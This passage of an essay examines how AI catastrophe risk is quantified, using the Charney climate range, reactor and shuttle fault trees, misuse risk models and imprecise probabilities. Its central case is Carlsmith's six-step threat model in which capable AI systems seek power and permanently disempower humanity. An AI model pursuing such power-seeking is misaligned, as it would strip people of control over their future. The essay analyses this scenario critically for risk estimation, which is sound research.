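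One of Kuhn's examples is electrical force. People who measured it with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Charles Coulomb found one in the 1780s because he already thought of electricity as a force between small charged points, and built an apparatus to measure that force. The earlier measurements were mostly useless, even as a rough version of Coulomb's law.

Temperature is a partial counterexample, since Regnault did good work without a settled theory of heat. But everybody already knew that fire makes things hotter, snow makes them colder, and two objects left touching end up equally warm. They would have rejected a thermometer whose readings contradicted these facts. Experts on AI risk have less to check their numbers against. Some think that more capable systems will be harder to control and others think the opposite, so neither pattern in the estimates would look obviously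 wrong to everybody.

Social scientists have faced this problem for longer. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) set out a theory of measurement for social science and medicine in which researchers must first say what a concept covers, then choose a suitable way to represent it, such as a scale or a ranking, and finally set procedures for applying it. Many people who publish estimates of AI risk skip the first step.

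The psychologist Joel Michell makes a more radical complaint, that psychologists put numbers on ability and attitude without testing whether these things are quantities. For length, we can lay two rods end to end and check that the lengths add up. Intelligence tests may let us rank people, but it doesn't follow that the difference in intelligence between scores of 100 and 110 is the same as the difference between 120 and 130. Michell blames a definition of measurement that the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave in 1946, which requires only that numbers be assigned to things according to a rule, and so gives those who accept it no reason to test whether the things are quantities.

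His objection clearly applies to scores for AI capability. A model that solves 60% of a set of problems isn't twice as capable as one that solves 30%, since on harder problems the same two models might score 20% and 1%. The objection applies differently to credences, because probability has a good scale and bets give a definite meaning to a person's place on it. Michell's question then becomes whether a person's confidence is definite enough to have a place on that scale. We can test that with choices like the forecaster's between the urn and the bet on a worldwide dictatorship, which showed that she had no single credence to measure.

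The historian Theodore Porter offers an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) for why people keep asking for numbers this weak. He argues that experts turn to numbers mainly when outsiders don't trust their judgement, and he describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit rules for dams and canals because rival agencies and other powerful opponents kept challenging its decisions. British actuaries in the mid-nineteenth century had more standing, and told Parliament that sound judgement couldn't be reduced to fixed rules.

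AI risk fits this account well. The researchers who worry about it are asking sceptical officials to restrict a profitable industry, and "I'm very worried" sounds more like an opinion than "10%" does. So the wide use of such numbers is no evidence that they measure anything. But Porter's history also supports some uses of numbers. The engineers' cost-benefit rules limited what officials could say, and because the rules were public, opponents could use them to attack a bad project. An expert who gives her P(doom) follows no such rule and can give any number she likes.

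### The Charney range

Climate science offers a case between the thermometer and P(doom). In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office wanted to know how far it could rely on predictions of warming from carbon dioxide. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. They put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and probably near 3 °C.

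The group had five simulations to go on, from two teams led by Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen. Only one of the five had been published. Manabe's gave 2 to 3 °C and Hansen's 3.5 to 3.9 °C. The group thought that Hansen's models exaggerated the effects of high clouds and melting snow, and that Manabe's mostly understated them. It therefore took 2 °C from Manabe as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's models as an upper bound. Then it subtracted 0.5 °C at the bottom for error and added 1 °C at the top, where it was less sure about the clouds:

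2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and 3.5 + 1 = 4.5

Charney and colleagues called the two bounds "at best informed guesses". Manabe later remembered an even simpler method, in which Charney subtracted 0.5 °C from Manabe's 2 °C and added 0.5 °C to Hansen's 4 °C. The report also didn't clearly say how confident the group was. In one passage, the group wrote that the warming "will be in the range", but the summary gives 3 °C with a "probable error" of 1.5 °C. To a statistician, that means the range has only a 50% chance of containing the true value.

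The estimated range for climate sensitivity has held up well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) describes the IPCC's changes to the range in 2007 and 2013. *Climate Sensitivity* (Gavin, 2020) reports the results of a review by Steven Sherwood and others, and *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues) gives the IPCC's 2021 figures.

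| Assessment | Likely range | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C (confidence unclear) | – |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | – |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | – |
| Sherwood review, 2020 | 2.3–4.5 °C | 2.0–5.7 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 2–5 °C |

So a rough range, worked out in less than a week and adjusted by guesswork, was still useful 40 years later. This is probably the best precedent for people who defend rough numbers about AI, though there are reasons to be careful with it.

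The Charney group may partly have been lucky. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that the group's stated uncertainty was "way, way too small", given how much was unknown in 1979. He thinks researchers have since learned a great deal about the climate but have also learned that they should have been more uncertain, and that these two changes roughly cancelled out, so the published range barely moved. The range may also have lasted because it was useful. In *boundary objects*, Lahn discusses a 1998 study by Jeroen van der Sluijs and others, who treated climate sensitivity as something scientists and policymakers could both use while understanding it differently. A figure that many people rely on is awkward to change. If scientists also start from the existing range when they make a new estimate, some of the agreement in the table comes from anchoring.

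New evidence constrained the low end of the range more than the high end. Forster and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the sensitivity is above 1.5 °C, but can't rule out values above 5 °C. Estimates from the newest, more detailed models vary more than those from the previous generation. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, say the true value is still actively debated and cite recent estimates from about 2.2 to 4.5 °C. If AI risk went the same way, decades of research might show that the danger isn't negligible but leave open whether it's enormous, which matters most for decisions about expensive precautions.

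The bigger difference is that the Charney group already knew enough to start from a basic figure and adjust it, whereas people judging the risk of AI catastrophe have no such figure. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat that the Earth sends into space by about 4 watts per square metre, a figure that physicists had checked against laboratory and satellite measurements. Hansen (2024) explains that the Earth would have to warm by 1.2 °C to make up for this if nothing else changed. Water vapour, ice and clouds do change, and the group had to judge how much warming they would add. Its range runs from a little over 1 to just under 4 times the basic 1.2 °C.

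Climate scientists could also test the range against a century of thermometer records and the climates of the distant past, which the Charney group hadn't done. These methods, like those of Wedgwood's critics, had different weaknesses, and they mostly pointed to about 3 °C. AI researchers have no comparable record of earlier civilisations that built such machines.

AI researchers could still copy how the Charney group reported its result. The group named the models it used, said which way it thought each was wrong, and gave a reason for each margin. When later researchers learned more about clouds, they knew which part of the estimate to change. An AI researcher who publishes a range can likewise give her probability for each step toward catastrophe and the evidence behind it. If an experiment then shows that a training method produces unintended aims less often than she assumed, other people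 can correct that step and recalculate. If she had published only "10%", they would have to ask her for a new estimate.

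## Building a risk estimate out of smaller estimates

A researcher who wants to publish a probability for each step toward catastrophe first has to choose the steps. Engineers call this decomposition. They divide an event that has never happened into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. The method works best when the smaller events happen often enough to count. By 1975, for example, no core had melted in an American power reactor of the usual type, but plant operators had seen many pumps and valves fail.

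### Reactors and the space shuttle

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used decomposition to estimate the risk from a whole power plant. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people for three years. They drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could either work or fail. A fault tree traces the failure of one of those systems back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

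Here is a tiny version with invented numbers. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts in one reactor in 1,000 each year. The core then melts only if both emergency pumps fail, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the yearly chance of a melt is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

Suppose that both pumps depend on one power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The pumps then fail together about 11 times as often as before, and the yearly chance of a melt rises to roughly 1 in 900,000. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a shared fault a common cause failure. It is easy to miss because each pump still looks reliable when tested alone.

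Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. That comes to 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors, the number they expected by about 1980. They expected most melts to kill nobody. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in an American city. They thought these probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

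Critics attacked the study, and the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent the group's findings to Congress. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that the margins of error were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common cause failures. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's report, was more favorable to nuclear power. It found that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, but also that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

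The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. Its staff could still use the study's trees to compare designs, rank the ways an accident might happen, and set priorities for research and inspections, but they could not use its probabilities as the main basis for a decision. People who plan AI research might reasonably do the same, breaking a risk into smaller estimates to direct effort without relying on the total.

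Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, reports that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of a melt, and both contributed to the accident. By the team's figures, the chance of a melt anywhere in the country between the publication of the team's study and the accident was under 2%. One accident doesn't refute that figure, but it suggests that the trees were more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk. Decomposition came back into favour, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now gives it a major role in regulation, alongside engineers' qualitative judgement.

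People who know the same machine well can still disagree about its risk by a factor of 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

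Breaking the risk down by part makes the managers' figure look even stranger. If a shuttle had 1,000 parts that could each destroy it by failing, each part would have to fail less than once in 100 million flights on average for that figure to be right, and no test programme could confirm a rate that low. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Any one of many failures can destroy a shuttle, so the small chances of each add up. Most decompositions of AI catastrophe instead describe several things that must all happen, and multiplying their chances gives a probability smaller than any of them.

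### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that humans permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
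|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unwanted ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
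| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and explained each figure, though he hadn't thought much about the 95% figure. He gave the fifth step only 40%, for instance, because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the defeat of humanity, and because governments might respond in time.

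Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves stick, but Carlsmith had no such records, so all six of his inputs are credences. Multiplying them doesn't make them any better founded. The table does give people a useful way to disagree, though. Someone who is certain that such AI will be possible by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Someone who thinks governments would nearly always stop the damage from spreading can lower the fifth figure and leave the others unchanged.

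The total is very sensitive to small changes that all go the same way. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 12%

and subtracting ten points from each gives

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 1.8%

Hardly anyone can tell a 40% credence from a 50% one on questions like these, yet the second total is less than a sixth of the first. Changes to the low figures affect the total most. Adding ten points to one of the 40% steps raises the total by a quarter, while adding ten to the 80% step raises it by an eighth. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, his totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

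In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Adding about eight percentage points to each of the first five steps would be enough to raise it that far. But the note has no new figures for the steps, so readers lose the main advantage of using steps, which is being able to tell where he changed his mind.

### Does adding steps make the answer too low?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages. Carlsmith described three ways the fallacy could affect his own estimate.

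People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and everyone's precautions have failed. Someone who answers with today's world in mind will probably choose too low a figure.

People also dislike giving probabilities near 100%. If a forecaster never goes above 90% for any step, her final estimate can't exceed about 35% with ten steps or about 12% with 20, even if every step is practically certain.

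Finally, a catastrophe may happen without following the list. Somebody could build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident. The product therefore leaves out some risk, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to account for it. He doesn't count catastrophes in which people misuse AI that stays under their control.

He replies that using fewer steps has its own bias. A person asked directly how likely an AI takeover is may forget how many things have to go wrong first. Some events require many conditions, and leaving those conditions out of the calculation doesn't remove them.

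Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, in which powerful AI becomes possible (65%), safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to his original answer. He didn't claim much for this check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. Asking people who have never seen the longer list would be more informative. Grossi's variations on the layers of safety showed that how finely a problem is divided also matters for lists of safeguards.

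I would not conclude from any of this that 5% is too low.

The biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their size for questions like these, and they could be smaller than the effect of Carlsmith's mood on his estimates. A forecaster can at least estimate the whole event directly, then estimate it in steps, and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

### Averaging over uncertain steps

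Carlsmith gave one figure for each step although he was unsure of all of them. A forecaster can instead give each step a range of values and see what totals the ranges produce. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent steps. For each one, the forecaster thinks the right probability is either 10% or 90%, and she has no idea which. Her average for each step is 50%, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 12.5%. The possible cases look like this:

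| Steps that are at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk in this case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

There is an even chance that the risk is below 1%. But the forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe, which is the average over all the cases weighted by their chances, is still 12.5%. Almost three quarters of that comes from the bottom row.

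An analysis of 42 people's answers about steps much like Carlsmith's used this kind of reasoning to reach a best estimate of about 1.6%. Combining the same answers in more ordinary ways gave totals between 10% and 50%. So large a drop has to come from a different kind of average, such as the median or the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product). Ranges alone can't explain it, because when the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, as in the table.

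Two biased coins show why a geometric mean is wrong here. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If you pick a coin at random and flip it, the chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is only 9.9%, and it is also 9.9% for tails, even though the two chances must add up to 100%.

Some forecasters avoid this contradiction by taking the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This gives the correct 50% for these two coins, but only because they are biased equally in opposite directions. With coins that land heads 50% and 1% of the time, the correct answer is 25.5%, but this method gives about 9%. Geometric means may still be a sensible way to pool several people's opinions about one event. But they are unsuitable for a government deciding whether to pay for safety tests, because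 the expected loss depends on the ordinary average.

The table does show that it would be worth finding out which row is true. The estimate would then either fall to between 0.1% and 8.1% or rise to 73%, and either result could change what people should do.

It also depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If one unknown fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, makes all three steps either 90% likely or 10% likely, with equal chances of each, the average risk is (72.9% + 0.1%) / 2, or 36.5%. That is almost three times the original answer, although the forecaster still gives each individual step a 50% chance.

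### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the list of steps is right. A forecaster can allow for a mistake in the list in the same way as for a flaw in the physicist's one-in-a-billion calculation, by estimating the risk if the list is right and the risk if it is wrong, then averaging the two, weighted by the probability of each case.

Ord and colleagues suggest decomposing the argument itself to estimate the chance that it is sound. Its background theory has to be adequate, the model has to fit the case, and the calculations have to be correct:

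P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Mistakes in the last part are surprisingly common. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

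Suppose a reader of Carlsmith is 90% sure of the theory that capable planning systems tend to seek power, 80% sure that the six steps describe the danger well enough, and 99% sure of the arithmetic. Her probability that the argument is sound is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or 71%. If she thinks the risk would be 1% should the argument be flawed, her total is

0.71 × 5.1% + 0.29 × 1% = 3.9%

If she thinks it would be 20%, her total is 9.4%. She has very little basis for choosing between 1% and 20%. Some methods, such as Dempster-Shafer theory, leave that part of the probability unassigned, as a gap between Belief and Plausibility.

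The correction matters far more for tiny probabilities, as with the physicist's figure. For example, Rasmussen's team gave a probability of one in a billion per reactor per year for the worst accident it considered, which would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards.

A second argument helps if it could fail only for different reasons than the first, because both are then less likely to be flawed than either alone. Carlsmith's three-step version shares its theory and most of its judgements with the original, so it doesn't count as such an argument.

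### Models of AI misuse

Researchers have recently applied decomposition to dangers for which there is at least some data. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed theirs mainly for cyberattacks by people who use AI. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of typical scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
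3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much an AI system could help, such as its score on a test of hacking skills.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total harm.

An invented example shows how modest changes build up:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
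|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of breaking in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then doing damage | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $81 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage quadruples.

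Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $200 million a year". Such a model can be tested fairly quickly. If it predicts ten times as much damage and real losses hardly change, the modellers know that something is wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method and separates three effects of AI: attacks succeed more often, attackers launch more of them, and attackers can target larger and better defended victims.

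Murray and colleagues want the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well. They acknowledge that there is little data on harm AI has caused, but note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on that risk. This limit may not be very informative. Twenty years without an attack would make a yearly chance of 20% hard to believe, but would be consistent with 1% or 0.01%. Loss of control is even harder to estimate, because it cannot happen in a world without AI, so the third step provides no baseline.

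Common cause failures are a problem for these models too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that most current models treat their factors as independent and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling such connections takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten.

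One proposed remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which others. The modeller gives each factor a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. She could enter a 70% chance of avoiding detection if the AI writes good malicious software and a 20% chance if it doesn't, instead of using one figure for both cases. Jackson, Raman and others have proposed such networks for deciding when the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks has crossed a limit that should trigger an audit or a pause. But the tables grow quickly. A factor with three yes-or-no influences needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of the figures. Standard networks also can't include loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adds that an attack can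 spread from one connected system to the next, so a model of a single target may miss much of the harm.

Because few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack, some modellers have tried asking language models to answer as experts. The models' answers can be consistent and correlate with those of human experts without being accurate. The language models are also the same kind of system as those being assessed.

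Nobody can yet check the totals properly. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but modellers of AI catastrophe are trying to prevent the events that would test their work. They can still test parts of a model. For example, they can give a random selection of novices access to an AI system, set all the novices a hacking task, and compare the difference in success between the two groups with the difference assumed in the model. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones the total depends on. Neither check reveals scenarios that the modellers never thought of, so participants in the workshop suspected that many current models give only a lower limit on the risk.

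A lower limit on risk is a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe, but it may be good enough for choosing between precautions. Two models might give expected losses of $50 million and $5 billion, yet better monitoring might prevent more damage than staff training under both. The nuclear regulators made a similar distinction in 1979, when they continued to accept comparisons between risks but stopped relying on the estimate of total risk.

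According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call on developers of the most advanced AI to assess large-scale risks, but mostly leave the method open. The California law covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, tells them to model and estimate risk with "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define the phrase, and experts disagree about what qualifies. Two companies could therefore assess the same danger, one with independent factors and the other with a network, get estimates that differ several-fold, and both claim to have followed the Code.

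## Ranges, belief functions and choices that do not need one probability

If two companies follow the same rules and get estimates that differ several-fold, they could publish a range that covers both. An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities used in place of a single one. Someone who gives AI catastrophe an imprecise probability of 1% to 50% thinks her evidence gives her no good reason to pick one figure in the range over another, so the range is not a margin of error around a best guess.

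In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects such ranges but illustrates their appeal. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. A confidence of 54% that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better than 18% or 91%, because the evidence doesn't favour any particular figure. Having little evidence doesn't always cause this problem. You know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but you should clearly be about 50% confident that it was.

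The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks that a precise credence is the wrong response to evidence of this kind, even for a faster or cleverer thinker. On his view, a person should keep every set of credences that the evidence doesn't exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives a similar motivation, that ordinary probability theory seems to credit people with "much richer and more determinate attitudes than seems warranted". For a coin with an unknown bias, Joyce would give a range instead of Scott Alexander's 50%.

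In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that they already accept imprecision and can only argue about how much a given case calls for. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can round a number for convenience and still think that a perfect reasoner would have an exact one.

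### Learning can widen a range

A person with a set of probabilities updates each of them separately. Suppose her range for catastrophe is 1% to 50%, and an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. At the low end her odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, or 9%. At the high end they go from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91%. Her new range, 9% to 91%, is wider than the old one even though the evidence was strong.

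She can't avoid arbitrary choices by including every probability between 0 and 1. With that range, no experiment could change it, because however much a result raised each probability, some would have started low enough to remain close to 0. To learn anything, she has to exclude some probabilities, and she needs a reason for doing so.

Sometimes a range widens whatever she learns, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin where you can't see it. She also knows whether a new AI model passed a safety test, and your range for that is 10% to 90%. She has promised to tell you whether the two results "match", meaning heads and a pass, or tails and a fail. She says they match. Take any probability x of a pass from your range:

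- heads and a pass has a probability of 0.5x
- tails and a fail has a probability of 0.5(1 − x)

These add up to 0.5, so the probability of heads is now 0.5x / 0.5 = x. Your credence in heads has gone from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. If she had said that the results didn't match, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also runs from 10% to 90%. So you knew before she spoke that you would end up with this range, even though the coin is fair.

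Dilation can make people avoid free information. Suppose you can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before your colleague speaks, the ticket is worth $50 to you. Afterwards, if you judge it by your lowest probability, it is worth $10 and you refuse it. You would therefore pay up to $10 to decide before hearing her. A person with a single credence never has to do this, because she can expect free information to leave her decisions at least as good. Critics take dilation as a sign that something is wrong with ranges. Defenders can reply that your colleague has linked a coin you understood to a test you don't, so you should now be less sure about the coin. An AI researcher might similarly widen her range when she learns that a well-understood safeguard works only if companies behave well.

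Ranges are also hard to grade. Under Brier's rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her real credence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem showing that no scoring rule with this property exists for imprecise probabilities. So scoring ranges, even against a long series of outcomes, wouldn't give forecasters the same incentive to report them honestly.

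### Elga's two bets

Elga's main objection is that nobody has a satisfactory rule for acting on a range. Suppose your range for a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A and then immediately offers you bet B. You know that both are coming, you learn nothing in between, and you care only about money.

| | H is true | H is false | Expected gain if P(H) = 10% | Expected gain if P(H) = 80% |
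|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

A person with a single credence accepts A if her credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. With your range, each bet is favorable at one end of the range and unfavorable at the other. Many rules for imprecise probabilities therefore allow you to refuse each bet, so you may refuse both and give up a certain $5. If you judge each bet separately by its worst expected result, you have to refuse both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

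He considers several ways to avoid this problem. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%, and value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. But it would be strange for evidence too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45% to justify a price of exactly $45. Or your range could narrow when you act, so that refusing A leaves you with 60% to 80% and you then accept B. But then someone who puts on a rain poncho would become confident that it will rain, though she has learned nothing about the weather.

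You could also remember refusing A and therefore plan to accept B. The forecaster who swapped tickets on a worldwide dictatorship could avoid giving away a dollar this way. Elga rejects this approach with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. B pays her the same whether or not she turned down A earlier, so he sees no reason why her earlier choice should affect whether she accepts B.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds Elga's argument incomplete. Planning ahead seems a fair answer to Elga, at least for institutions. Sally can see at the start that, whatever the probability, refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, so she can decide not to refuse both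 and keep to that decision. A government can commit itself in the same way with a written budget.

Elga's conclusion would also do little to help someone choose between 10% and 12%. He claims only that a perfectly rational person has some exact credence, and leaves open whether two such people with the same evidence could have different credences.

### The case against best guesses

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes someone wondering whether working for a pause in AI development would lower existential risk. A pause could give safety researchers more time, but less careful developers might ignore it and catch up. After a lot of thought, this person can't say that lowering the risk is more likely than raising it, less likely, or equally likely. DiGiovanni represents this person's view with a probability range of 45% to 65% that a pause would lower the risk.

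He distinguishes suspended judgment from a credence of exactly 50% with the same kind of test as the extra dollar on the urn prize. Suppose an open letter calling for a pause had 34,000 signatures and now has 40,000, and she takes signatures as slight evidence for a pause. If she has suspended judgment, the new signatures needn't tip her towards the pause.

DiGiovanni argues that if she averaged her range to get one number, she would have no better grounds for the weights in that average than for a single credence. Even the midpoint depends on whether she takes it before or after combining probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, each with a probability between 10% and 90%. The probability of both ranges from 1% to 81%, with a midpoint of 41%, but multiplying the midpoints of the two steps gives 25%.

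Another reply is that forecasters who give precise figures on world politics do much better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts this but points out that nobody has shown such skill for the far future. He also admits that the ends of a range are arbitrary, since 42% to 66% would have served as well as 45% to 65%. He claims only that a range is less arbitrary than a single figure.

To choose between actions, DiGiovanni starts with a rule called maximality, under which you prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in your set. If you care about all the effects of your actions into the far future, the rule excludes very few options. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares giving to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria with giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. Bednets may increase population growth, which would affect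 natural resources, wild animals and technology in ways nobody can add up, so maximality permits either gift. DiGiovanni suggests that people can then decide on other moral grounds, such as a duty to stop present atrocities. He adds that the rule still works for everyday aims, since using the pavement is safer than wandering blindly in the road under any sensible probability.

He has since argued that people haven't thought in any detail about many of the consequences of their actions, and that impartial altruists therefore have no justification for preferring any action to any other. A common objection is that this argument would also apply to eating a sandwich, which might have some terrible effect that nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni answers that people understand sandwiches and have eaten many of them, so the remaining imprecision is too small to affect the choice. The dispute is then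 about how much imprecision a choice involves, and most AI policy involves more than eating a sandwich but less than trying to influence the far future.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies to this argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people with very imprecise probabilities can rule out some options. Elga's bets show how. Suppose you may take at most one of A and B. Each bet is worse than refusing both at some probabilities between 10% and 80%, so maximality lets you refuse. But refusing is never the best choice, because A is better than refusing below 60% and B is better than refusing above 40%. If you toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, your expected gain is $2.50 at every probability, so you have a reason not to refuse.

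Clifton, one of the judges, liked this argument but doubted its practical value, because an option that is best under one set of probabilities may be terrible under another. In his example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on some assumptions, but on others it would be much better to leave and campaign for a pause. Another prizewinner, Magnus Vinding, objected that maximality doesn't rank two options if their order under just one member of the set differs from their order under all the others, and he proposed degrees of preference. Clifton thought the edges of people's ranges were too fuzzy even for this. The three judges, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Mogensen, said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds.

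The Effective Altruism Forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* avoids the problem by agreeing with Elga that credences should be precise. But people can decide about safety tests without settling that debate. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest when an action, such as a pause, could either raise or lower the risk. If the worst a test can do is waste money, deciding whether to run it is much easier.

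### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn's 2026 brief for CSET recommends a different alternative, Dempster-Shafer theory, which keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it. Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three.

- The Belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6, because you know of only one star.
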